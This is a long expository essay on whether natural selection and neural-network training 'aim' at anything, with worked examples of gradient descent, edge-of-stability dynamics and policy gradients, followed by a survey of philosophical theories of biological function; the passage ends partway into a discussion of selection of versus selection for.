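Biologists who study behaviour can reasonably reply that assuming organisms maximise fitness often gives the right answer. Fisher's argument about sex ratios is a famous example. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren. This advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. Males and females are close to equal in number in many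 species, including some in which a few males do most of the mating. A population with far more females than males could often grow faster, so someone who assumed that selection maximises the population's average fitness would predict the wrong ratio.

*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) defends a continuing role for optimality models, which find the best available option, whether or not adaptationism holds up. Adaptationism is roughly the view that selection has shaped most traits to be optimal. This defence seems right, because these models can predict a trait well if selection on it has been steady and the genetic obstacles have been small. Birch recommends looking for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. A successful prediction is then evidence about that trait, but it does not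 show that selection was pursuing fitness, just as the law of refraction does not show that light was trying to save time.

### Selection and the four properties of aiming

Natural selection often tends towards an end in the sense that a marble in a bowl tends towards the bottom. In the hawk–dove game, hawks fight over food and doves avoid fights. In Grafen's simulations of this game, hawks became more common when they started at 10% of the population and rarer when they started at 85%, moving the population towards an even mix in both cases. But this mix does not maximise average fitness. With Grafen's payoffs, and before any allowance for crowding, it averages 5.6 offspring each, fewer than the 6.25 that a population of doves would average.

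Selection can also be self-correcting. In the same game, the advantage of hawks over doves is proportional to how far hawks are below half of the population, and it becomes a disadvantage when they are above half. The distance from half controls the adjustment, and the organisms supply the energy for it by living and breeding. Selection corrects the mix of types here, but it did not correct the falling fitness of the cooperators and defectors.

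Natural selection has no foresight. Kimbrough quotes an example from the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane about flowering plants, whose pollen grains grow tubes down into the flower and compete to fertilise it. A gene that would benefit the adult plant can't spread if it slows the growth of these tubes, because other pollen fertilises the flower first.

Natural selection does not contain a representation of a goal. Under the replicator rule, births and deaths alone can move a population toward high fitness, or toward an even mix of hawks and doves, without anything in the population representing that outcome.

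## What gradient descent and reinforcement learning do

Natural selection works through births and deaths, and nobody has to calculate anything. Training a network is a calculation from start to finish, so it is easier to say exactly what happens at each step. For a model with a single weight w, gradient descent repeats the update

w ← w − η · dL/dw.

Here dL/dw is the slope of the loss L at the current weight, and η is the step size (or learning rate), which an engineer sets.

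Suppose the loss is L = (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. The slope is 2(w − 3), so at w = 0 the slope is −6 and the loss is 9. A step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Every later step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. A step size of 1.1 moves w from 0 to 6.6, which is further from 3, and the loss rises to 12.96. The next step takes w to −1.32 and the loss to about 18.7, and the swings keep growing.

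The update doesn't refer to the point where the loss is lowest. A different loss, L = 9 − 6w, also has a value of 9 and a slope of −6 at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step again goes to 0.6, even though this loss keeps falling as w increases and has no lowest point.

Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as w changes. If the curvature is S everywhere, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηS, so the swings grow if S is above 2/η. In the example S is 2, which is below 2/η for the small step size (20) and above it for the large one (about 1.8).

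A real network may have billions of weights, each with its own slope. The gradient is the full list of these slopes. Roberts and Yaida point out in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) that we know how a network computes its output because people built it. The hard question is why it ends up computing one function rather than another.

### What "aims at low loss" leaves out

"It aims at low loss" is a poor description of gradient descent, partly because most training steps don't use the loss over the whole dataset. Computing that for every step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent uses the slope of the loss on a small random batch. Suppose there are two training examples, with losses (w − 2)² and (w − 4)². Their average is lowest at w = 3. But if each batch contains one example, a step from w = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight off this best value to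 either 2.8 or 3.2, and the average loss rises slightly either way.

The loss may also have many lowest points. With two weights a and b and the loss (a + b − 3)², any pair that adds up to 3 has zero loss. The slope is always the same for both weights, so they move by equal amounts. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent with a small step size ends at (1.5, 1.5), and starting from (2, 0) it ends at (2.5, 0.5). It ends at the zero-loss pair nearest its starting point, although the loss is equally low at all the others. Researchers call this kind of tendency implicit bias.

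Step size can introduce a bias too. Let the loss be (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever a and b multiply to 1. At those points the steepest curvature is 2(a² + b²), which is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and about 32 at (4, 0.25). With a step size of 0.1, the curvature must be below 20 for gradient descent to be stable, so it can settle at the first pair, but a tiny displacement from the second leads to growing oscillations. With a small enough step size, it could settle at either.

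Large networks show related biases. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) reviews earlier work that found that training tends toward flat low-loss regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and toward classifiers that separate their categories by a wide margin. Two engineers could therefore use the same loss and data but different step sizes and get models that behave differently on new inputs, even though "it aims at low loss" describes both equally well.

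### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using all the data at each step and tracked their sharpness, meaning the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Sharpness tended to rise to the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hover there. From then on, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer stretches. Step sizes small enough to avoid this made training slower, and in one comparison a network needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

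On a simple bowl, crossing the limit would make the swings grow forever. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why this doesn't happen in a network. Picture the weights swinging from side to side across a valley while they drift along it, and let x be their distance from the middle. Averaged over the swings, the gradient is roughly

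(gradient of the loss at the middle) + ½ · (average of x²) · (gradient of the sharpness).

The second term pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the valley, and pushes harder as the swings get wider. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, the push weakens, and the sharpness can rise again. This is negative feedback, much like a thermostat's.

Cohen and Damian's group also calculated a smoothed path, the "central flow", which leaves out the swings but keeps their lasting effect. The loss never rises along this path, so it is fair to say that training tends to lower the loss if this refers to the smoothed path and not to each step. The derivation is informal, and its predictions get worse at very large step sizes, but they closely matched the training of several kinds of network.

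Litman gives an exact formula for a single step. If the step has length d and the (suitably weighted) average curvature along it is r, the loss changes by

−(d²/2η)(2 − ηr).

For the large step in the first example, where d = 6.6, η = 1.1 and r = 2, the formula correctly gives a rise of 3.96. Adding the formula up over a whole run shows why curvature can approach 2/η. The sum of d²(2/η − r) equals twice the total fall in the loss, and the loss can fall only so far. If the sum of the squared steps grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average curvature along the steps must approach 2/η. Both conditions are necessary. With a step size of 0.1 in the first example, the squared steps add up to just 1, and the curvature stays at 2, far below the 2/η value of 20. With a step size of 1.1, the sum of the squared steps grows without bound, but so does the loss, and the curvature stays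 at 2 although 2/η is about 1.8.

Why sharpness rises at all is less clear. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image-recognition networks with ten variants of gradient descent and a very wide range of step sizes. After they adjusted for each variant's effective step size, the variants' loss and sharpness curves almost coincided until training neared the edge. With every variant, sharpness fell at the lowest step sizes and rose at middling ones, but the shape of the curve differed between kinds of network. This suggests that the rise comes more from the network and its loss than from the update rule.

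Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that gradient descent at the edge of stability is constantly "trying" (their quotation marks) to increase the sharpness but is held back. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit. The goal word is useful here because it stands for a prediction that someone can check. But it could also mislead, because someone who judged only by persistence could conclude that gradient descent aims at high sharpness, even though sharpness appears nowhere in the loss and no engineer asked for it.

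*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) studies training on random batches. It distinguishes the wobble caused by differences between batches, as in the case with two training examples, from swings caused by curvature. A larger step size makes the wobble wider but leaves it stable, whereas at the edge of stability a larger step size can throw the weights out of the valley. In this kind of training, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, hovers near 2/η. The sharpness of the full loss settles below that level, and lower still with smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) attributes this gap to noise from the batches, which adds to the swings and so strengthens the push towards flatter regions.

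That push affects some training examples more than others. According to *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), its effect on an example depends on how the example's gradient aligns with the gradient of the sharpness, and on how long the example's gradient stays large. So the step size can influence which examples a network learns well, which would be hard to guess from the loss alone.

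### Reinforcing what the model did

In reinforcement learning, the simplest policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a).

Here θ stands for all the weights, a is the action the model took, π(a) is the probability it had given that action, R is the reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The update moves the weights in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

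Suppose a model has two actions, A and B, and one adjustable score for each. The probability of A is e^(A's score) divided by the sum of e^(A's score) and e^(B's score). Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The model happens to take A and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of the log-probability of A is 0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and A's probability rises to about 52.5%. A reward of 0 would have left both scores unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered A's probability to about 47.5%.

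If B's reward were 10, the update would be the same, because it doesn't depend on B's reward. An action that the model never takes is never reinforced, however large its reward would be. Its probability can still change as a side effect, since punishing one action makes the others more likely, and in a large network, reinforcing one action can also make similar ones more likely.

People have reason to say that this procedure maximises reward. The gradient of log π(a) is the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a), and the division makes up for the fact that the model takes likely actions more often. Averaged over the actions the model might take, the update therefore points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the example, updates from the 50–50 starting point favour B on average. But a training run depends on the actions the model actually takes. If the first several are all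 A, B becomes rarer, and fewer later updates will reflect its reward of 10.

The training program uses reward as a multiplier in this calculation. Whether a model trained this way comes to want reward is a separate question.

### How training differs from natural selection

Gradient descent calculates which way to change the weights before it changes them. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection acts on them afterwards. The policy-gradient update is in between. The model's choice of action is partly random and the reward comes afterwards, as with a mutation, but the program then calculates which way to change each weight. An action the model never tries can't earn a reward, however useful it would be, just as a mutation that never occurs can't spread.

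Ordinary training changes one model, and each new set of weights replaces the last. When the step size of 1.1 raised the loss to 12.96, training continued from the worse weight because the old one was gone. A population, by contrast, contains many variants at once, so a harmful mutation usually disappears because its carriers compete with rivals that lack it.

The engineer also writes the loss down, and can calculate it for any weights, including ones that training never reaches. Nobody wrote down fitness, and it can change as the population changes, which is how selection could drive the cooperators and defectors to ever lower average fitness. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't decline in that way if the steps are small and use all the data. (Reinforcement learning among several models can, because each model's reward may depend on what the others have learned.)

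Despite these differences, mutation has a precise connection to gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple scheme in which a program adds a small random number to every weight of a network and then checks the loss. In one version, it keeps the change only if the loss hasn't gone up. Suppose w = 0 in the first example and the possible mutations are +0.01 and −0.01. The program keeps the first and rejects the second, so the average movement is +0.005, which is downhill, even though the program never calculates a slope.

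Whitelam and colleagues proved that as the mutations become vanishingly small, this version follows gradient descent with added noise, except that its average speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. In another version, the program sometimes accepts changes that raise the loss, but is less likely to accept larger increases. The average path of that version is the same as that of ordinary gradient descent.

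They checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 mutation runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. Single runs could look very different, especially when the program accepted some harmful changes. Larger mutations made the average differ from the gradient descent result, and very large ones prevented the network from learning in a reasonable time.

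The proof assumes a single network, with no population or mating, and a loss that depends only on the network's weights. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that also mutate how a network is wired, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. The result shows that blind variation plus a test can achieve the same thing as following a calculated slope, but not that natural selection in the wild is gradient descent, because the proof leaves out most of what makes wild populations complicated.

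It also hides a large difference in efficiency. By their formula for the version that rejects every harmful change, the average downhill movement per mutation is about 0.4 times the typical change to a single weight. But a mutation changes all 7,489 weights at once, so its total length is about 87 times that typical change, and nearly all of the movement is sideways.

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) rewrites the first term of the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and a trait, as the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. Gradient descent multiplies a step size by a slope, so variance in a population plays the same role as step size in training.

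Suppose half a population has a trait value of −0.1 and half has 0.1, with relative fitnesses of 0.4 and 1.6. The trait's variance is 0.01 and the slope of relative fitness against the trait is 6, so the average trait moves from 0 to 0.06. Gradient descent on (w − 3)², starting at 0 with a step size of 0.01, makes the same move. Selection then uses up the variation and stops at 0.1 unless mutation supplies new values, while gradient descent continues to 3.

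Frank's full law is

change = (metric × force) + bias + noise.

The force is the slope, and the metric is the variance, step size or other quantity that scales it. Bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which many training programs add by carrying over part of their earlier steps. Frank fits natural selection, gradient descent and the training method Adam into this form, and says that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. This makes it useful for comparing methods, but it can't be evidence that evolution and training will produce similar things. Any change would fit the law, since whatever the slope doesn't explain goes into the other terms.

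Frank also writes that natural selection "implicitly runs an inductive process", inferring hidden rules from the types that have spread. Learning algorithms, by contrast, usually start with the rule, because someone has supplied a performance function. The contrast is sound, but "infers" needs the same care as "aims". Successful variants become common without the population having to draw any conclusion, although a biologist can learn something about the environment from their spread.

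### Gradient descent and the four properties of aiming

Gradient descent tends towards an end if the step size is suitable. In the first example, a step size of 0.1 brings w to 3 from any starting point. Large networks also usually reach low loss from many random starts, though with different weights.

Gradient descent also corrects deviations, at least in simple cases. If someone changes w from 3 to 10, the slope becomes 14 and the next step moves w back towards 3. A bigger gap produces a bigger correction. The computer supplies the energy. But like the marble in a bowl with two dips, w can settle in the shallower one, and the same corrections then keep it there. The slope measures distance from the lowest loss only in special cases. At the edge of stability, feedback holds the sharpness near a value that nobody chose as a target.

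Gradient descent involves hardly any foresight. The slope shows how a tiny change to the weight would affect the loss, but the program doesn't check the effect of the actual step, so it can take a step of 1.1 that increases the loss. Momentum uses past slopes and makes no forecast. The mutation scheme in Whitelam's paper arguably involves more foresight, because the program calculates the new loss before it accepts a change.

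Training differs most from natural selection in what it represents. The training program contains a formula for the loss, and often the correct answers as well. In the first example, the code contains the number 3, much as a thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees. If the dial setting counts as a simple representation of an end, so does the number in the code. For a large network, though, the program contains no description of the weights that would give the lowest loss. Whatever the program does represent is also not part of the trained model, which will run exactly as before if an engineer deletes the loss formula after training.

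The engineers who choose the loss do have aims, but low loss on the training data is seldom their goal. They often stop training while that loss is still falling, because a model that keeps memorising its examples may do worse on new ones.

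## What it means for a trait to have a function

Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood and that zebras have stripes to deter biting flies, even if they would never say that natural selection wants anything. They treat such statements as factual claims that can be true or false. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about what would make them true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three requirements for a theory of biological function. Such a theory should distinguish functions from lucky accidents, since noses hold up glasses but that isn't their function. It should show how a trait's function can help explain why the trait is there. It should also allow for malfunction, so that a heart that has stopped can still have the function of pumping. Some philosophers reject one or another of these requirements, but most of the debate starts from them.

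Because traits can malfunction, philosophers often call functions "normative", which can sound as if nature issued instructions. The philosopher Justin Garson deliberately uses the word to mean only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it. Medicine needs at least this notion of failure, since doctors treat parts of the body that fail.

### Wright's definition

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright defined a thing's function as an effect that meets two conditions:

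(a) the thing is there because it has this effect, and

(b) the effect comes about because the thing is there.

Under clause (a), holding up glasses is not a function of the nose, because that is not why people have noses. Clause (b) separates functions from ordinary causes. A boulder may be at the bottom of a hill because it rolls easily, but its rolling is not a consequence of its being at the bottom.

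Allen, Bekoff and Lauder point out in *Nature's Purposes* that the definition makes sense if it is about types of trait and not single instances. Clause (a) can look like backward causation when applied to a single heart, which has to exist before it can pump and so can't exist because of its own pumping. But earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept their owners alive to have offspring, and the offspring grew hearts too. What past hearts did therefore helps explain why there are hearts today.

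Wright meant his definition to cover tools as well as organs. In 1976 Christopher Boorse attacked it with cases in which something persists because of its own effects, and so fits both clauses, but has no function. In one, a scientist notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. In another, a man's obesity stops him from exercising, and the lack of exercise keeps him obese, but preventing exercise is not the function of obesity.

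### Adding natural selection

The selected-effects theory, which Ruth Millikan set out in 1984 and Karen Neander defended in 1991, defines a trait's function as an effect that earlier instances of the trait had and that caused selection to spread or preserve the trait. The broken hose has no function on this theory, because it doesn't descend from hoses that left more copies of themselves by leaking.

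Millikan, Neander and others word the theory differently. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, combine the versions into one definition with four conditions. Applied to zebras, deterring flies is a function of stripes if:

- some ancestral zebras had stripes and others did not;
- stripes made it more likely that a zebra would deter flies;
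- deterring flies caused some striped zebras to leave more offspring than they would have left without stripes;
- this advantage influenced how common stripes are now.

Stripes also attract photographers, but that isn't their function unless it, too, helped striped zebras to leave more offspring. (It is often hard to find out which of a trait's effects made the difference.)

The theory explains malfunction. A trait has its function because of its history, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition, so a trait can have a function it is unable to perform. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* treats this as important. A trait may even fail almost every time. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few that did so in the past are the reason sperm exist today.

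It is less clear how much selection a function requires. A trait can spread through a small population mostly by luck, with only slight help from some useful effect. Kingsbury argues that any degree of selection is enough, while John Matthewson has suggested that traits have functions to a greater or lesser degree. Kingsbury's answer is simpler, but if it is right, some true statements about a trait's function will explain very little about why the trait spread.

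### Feathers and recent history

A trait's function can change. Feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then become useful for keeping warm, and later for controlling flight. If a trait's function is whatever first caused it to spread, all feathers would be for display, even wing feathers that a bird now uses only to fly.

In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. On his "modern history" theory, a flight feather is for flying if selection has recently preserved it because it helps the bird fly, regardless of what feathers did for dinosaurs. A down feather on the same bird can be for warmth. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba had coined the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and then took on another. They thought the older word, "pre-adaptation", implied that evolution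 had prepared the trait in advance.

It is hard to say what counts as recent. Paul Griffiths suggested the last evolutionarily significant period, which seems to rename the problem more than solve it. Traits that no longer vary raise another difficulty. If every member of a species has long had the same version of a trait, selection has had no alternatives to remove. A defender can reply that harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. That is probably true of hearts, but someone would have to check it for other traits.

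### Functions without a selective past

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that a natural trait's function explains why the trait is there. An artefact's function can explain why it has a particular part. A sundial has a pointer because its maker believed the pointer's shadow would show the time. Suppose instead that a stone fell from a ruined building, stuck upright in a mosaic floor, and happened to work as a sundial. If local people had used it for centuries, telling the time would be its function, but this wouldn't explain how the stone got there. Cummins thought hearts are like the stone, because nobody put them there for a reason.

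Cummins's main biological example was the contractile vacuole, a small chamber that single-celled freshwater organisms use to expel excess water. Some marine species also have one, although their problem is too little water. Cummins concluded that the vacuole's usefulness cannot be why an organism has one. An organism has a vacuole because its inherited genes specify one, and they would do so even if it were useless. Selection can remove some genetic plans from a population, but it can't change the plan that an organism inherits.

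This seems right about individual organisms, but selected-effects theorists are mainly trying to explain what populations are like. If organisms without vacuoles died out because they burst, that helps explain why the survivors have vacuoles. Cummins himself allowed that functions may help explain why organisms of this sort still exist. The marine species may have inherited their vacuoles from freshwater ancestors, in which case the same explanation would apply, but the selection would have happened earlier.

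On Cummins's own account, which philosophers call the causal-role theory, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. A pigeon's wings have the function of producing lift because lift contributes to the capacity to fly. If pigeons had plenty of food and no predators, flying might only waste their energy, but Cummins would still say that their wings are for flying. His theory also applies to engine pistons, and it suits anyone who wants to know how a thing works rather than where it came from.

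The theory's weakness is that it excludes very little. A nose contributes to a face's capacity to hold up glasses, and a tumour's blood vessels contribute to its capacity to grow, so the theory counts both contributions as functions. Some philosophers think the tumour example supports the theory, since researchers do study how tumours work, but the nose example shows that the theory fails the test of separating functions from lucky accidents. The theory also has trouble with malfunction, because it implies that a heart with a hole that prevents it from circulating enough blood lacks that function. Cummins accepted this consequence and denied that a theory of function has to explain malfunction.

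Organisational theories are meant to be stricter without relying on selection. They count an effect of a part as a function if it helps maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. For example, the heart circulates blood, which carries the oxygen that the heart's muscle cells need to live. A mother's milk is a harder case because it maintains her offspring and not her. Organisational theorists can treat parent and offspring as one system, but Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that this turns the theory into a version of Wright's.

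Forward-looking theories, such as the one Bigelow and Pargetter defend in *Functions*, identify a trait's functions with effects that tend to keep the trait going now or in the future. Whether an effect helps depends on the environment, so a theorist has to specify which environment counts, usually the species' natural habitat. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that this reintroduces history, because a species' natural habitat depends on its past. Conley (2025) replies in *Functions and History* that Garson has misread the theories he criticises.

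### Swampman and Harvey

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turned it into an exact physical copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps blood exactly as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects theory it has no function. The theory therefore implies that if the heart stopped, Swampman would die without any part of him having malfunctioned. On the causal-role and organisational theories, his heart has the function of pumping blood from the first beat.

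In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Garson accepts the similarly odd conclusion that a person's spontaneously generated double would have a heart that pumps blood, but not a mechanism for pumping it. His defence of the selected effects theory relies on Millikan's idea that it is meant as a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O". Chemists didn't arrive at that definition by asking what people would call water in imaginary cases.

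This seems a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but the Swampman case still illustrates a drawback of the theory. A cardiologist could treat him as she treats anyone else, using what she knows about how hearts work, even though his heart has no function according to the theory.

William Harvey's work raises a similar problem for the view that functions are selected effects. He worked out that the heart pumps blood around the body more than two centuries before Darwin published the *Origin*, so he seems to have known the heart's function without knowing about natural selection. Millikan can answer that he could recognise a function without knowing what makes it one, just as people recognised water long before they had heard of hydrogen. Neander answers that she is analysing what modern biologists mean by "function", so what the word meant in Harvey's time is not evidence against her analysis.

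Both answers work, but Harvey's evidence fits the causal-role theory best. He studied how the heart moves and where the blood goes, and he never claimed to have found the final cause of the circulation. He discovered what the heart contributes, but it took a further discovery to show that this contribution helps explain why animals have hearts.

Many philosophers conclude that biology needs both ideas. Godfrey-Smith holds that Wright's functions and Cummins's are both real, and distinct. Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* gives two examples from recent biology. Tim Caro and colleagues studied the function of zebra stripes to learn why zebras have them, so they gathered historical data on where tsetse flies lived. Kathleen Prudic and colleagues studied the function of the eyespots on butterflies' wings, but only to show how eyespots help butterflies survive now, by drawing attacks away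 from vital organs.

A researcher's branch of biology doesn't reliably show which meaning of "function" they have in mind. Physiologists rarely mention selection, but they can't analyse every individual body, so they describe a body in which every part works normally. Neander argues that this idea of normal working relies on selected effects, even if physiologists never say so.

### How much of the human genome is functional?

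The two meanings of "function" became a public issue in 2012, when ENCODE, a large project to catalogue what human DNA does, announced that over 80% of the human genome is functional. Many biologists had thought most of the genome was "junk". ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in some biochemical activity in at least one type of cell, for example if a protein attached to it or the cell copied it into RNA.

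Critics, including the biologists Dan Graur and Ford Doolittle, replied that this standard was far too loose. Proteins can attach to DNA without benefiting the organism. Some critics added that ENCODE had confused causal roles with selected effects.

The selected-effects reading gives a much lower figure. If a stretch of DNA does something useful, selection tends to remove mutations that damage it, so its sequence changes more slowly than that of useless DNA. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Rands and colleagues used this difference to estimate the share of the genome that selection is currently preserving. They measured recent selection, so their estimate fits Godfrey-Smith's version of the theory better than a version about origins.

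Scientists from ENCODE responded in 2014 that molecular biology needs both notions of function. In 2020 the project published a register of possible regulatory elements, which are stretches of DNA that may help switch genes on and off. They covered 7.9% of the human genome. This category is narrower than the one behind the 2012 figure, so the lower number isn't a retraction.

Estimates that 80% and 8% of the human genome is functional can both be accurate, because they measure different things. The 80% figure isn't evidence against junk DNA if "junk" means DNA that selection doesn't preserve. It also looks too high for a count of causal roles, because Cummins required a part to contribute to some capacity of a larger system, and a protein that attaches to DNA by chance may contribute to nothing. Garson, in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, calls ENCODE's claims "probably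 exaggerated".

### When the simple story leaves too much out

Selected-effects theorists usually defend their theory by arguing that it alone shows how a function can explain why a trait is there. Christie and colleagues argue that the theory does this only when evolution is simple.

Suppose that biting flies can evolve a preference for whichever coat is common. Most of the animals they bite have plain coats, so the flies prefer those, and stripes protect zebras only because stripes are rare. If most animals had stripes, the flies would come to prefer them, and stripes would attract more bites. Deterring flies still meets all four conditions for being the function of stripes. But "zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies" omits the most important part of the explanation, which is that stripes deter flies only because they are rare.

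That case is imaginary, but the Gouldian finch of northern Australia presents a similar complication. About a quarter have red heads and the rest have black. Red-headed finches have more testosterone and drive the others out of nesting holes, while black-headed ones put more effort into raising their young. As red heads become more common, red-headed birds spend more time fighting each other.

This is roughly the hawk–dove game. If a nesting hole is worth V and losing a fight costs C, with C greater than V, hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is V/C. For example, let V be 1 and C be 4. When a quarter of the birds are hawks, a hawk gains on average

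¼ × (1 − 4)/2 + ¾ × 1 = 0.375

per encounter, and a dove gains ¾ × ½ = 0.375. Neither type can then spread at the other's expense.

The four conditions imply that high testosterone has the function of winning nesting holes. But this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds have high testosterone, or fully explain why there are any red-headed birds. In models of this species, a population of red-headed birds could not sustain itself without the more productive black-headed ones.

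Christie and colleagues expect defenders to retreat to the weaker claim that a trait's function is relevant to explaining why the trait exists. They think this would count too many effects as functions. Doctors with stethoscopes have saved many lives by listening to hearts, so the sounds that hearts make would have some relevance to why people have hearts. Defenders could instead apply the theory only to traits that evolved in simple conditions, but that would exclude a great many traits. Christie and colleagues do accept the theory for traits that keep their advantage as they spread.

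Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is never a complete explanation. Even in the simplest case, biologists also need to know which alternatives existed and how the trait was inherited. He thinks the theory's purpose is to make function claims objective. For that, it is enough that someone who knew a population's full evolutionary history could work out the functions, even if nobody could work out the history from the functions.

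Okasha also argues that the theory works well wherever evolution reaches a stable balance. At that point each finch is doing as well as it can, given what the others do. This holds even if all the finches began with red heads and red heads steadily declined to a quarter of the population. In that case red heads never spread, but they still persist because red-headed birds win nesting holes.

Okasha's own worry is about populations whose mix of types never settles. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and take large territories from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings on the orange males' territories, but blue-throated males can beat them. Each type beats one rival and loses to the other, so their numbers rise and fall in cycles. At any time, most males are using a strategy that isn't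 the best available. The selected-effects theory implies that these strategies have functions, and Okasha thinks this is wrong.

But an orange-throated male exists partly because aggression won territories for his ancestors during earlier upswings. Without those upswings, there might be no orange-throated males left. Winning territories can therefore help to explain why the strategy survives, even in years when it is becoming less common.

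According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson replies that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what function claims are supposed to explain. In the two-thousand-year philosophical debate about final causes, it is often necessary to cite a trait's recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full story is more complicated. Elsewhere Garson says that a function is only part of the causal explanation of why a trait is present at all. He gives the example of the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1% of males look like females. These males' unusual features have functions although hardly any ruffs have them.

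These replies defend the theory by reducing what it must do. In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, Dewey asks why anyone should then single out selected effects from the other factors a full explanation needs. One reasonable answer is that people who ask what a trait is for want to know about its effects, not about mutation rates or the number of rivals. But their interest in effects doesn't make the selected effect the most important cause.

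### What follows from a function claim

If deterring flies is the selected-effect function of zebra stripes, then zebras have stripes now partly because stripes deterred flies in the past. The claim also provides a standard for malfunction, since a zebra's stripes may fail to deter flies. A causal-role claim explains how a part contributes to what a system can do, but not why the part is there.

Neither claim implies that the part has a goal. Stripes don't change when a fly approaches, so they don't correct errors or reach the same end by different routes. Kidneys do adjust to changes in the blood, but physiologists learn this by studying how kidneys work, and could do so without knowing anything about how kidneys evolved.

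A function doesn't give natural selection an aim either, since stripes could spread through births and deaths alone.

A trait's function doesn't guarantee the organism a benefit or create a duty for it. In some species of salmon, for example, reproduction kills the fish. Some evolutionary theorists conjecture that psychopathy, or a feature of it such as lack of empathy, is an advantage as long as few people have it. Suppose they are right, and lack of empathy spread because it helped people exploit others. A psychopath who never exploits anyone would then have a trait that isn't performing its function, but that would give him no reason to exploit people.

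## Telling what was selected for from what came with it

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts left more offspring than animals without them, pumping and thumping both became more common. On the selected-effects theory, only pumping is a function of hearts, because only pumping helped the animals leave more offspring. The theory therefore needs a way to separate traits that help from traits that merely accompany them.

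In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with his young son's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as having four platforms, with holes that get smaller at each level down, and balls of different sizes and colours. When a child shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. Suppose these balls are all green and no others are. In Sober's terms, there is selection of green balls but selection for smallness. A small red ball would also have fallen to the bottom, and a large green one would have stayed near the top.

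*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines "selection of" and "selection for" in evolution. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. The covariance in the Price equation measures only the first. If exactly the same animals have hearts that pump blood and hearts that thump, the two traits have the same covariance with fitness, so counting offspring can't show which was selected for.

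Traits are often inherited together in real populations. One gene can have two effects, or two genes can be so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. A useless or even harmful gene can then spread because its neighbour is useful, which biologists call hitchhiking. To find out which gene matters, an experimenter can disable one, then the other, then both. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, suggests the same test for hearts, asking how well an animal would do if its heart thumped without pumping or pumped silently.

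### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet moved past it. Was its detector selected for finding flies, for finding food, or for finding small, dark, moving things?

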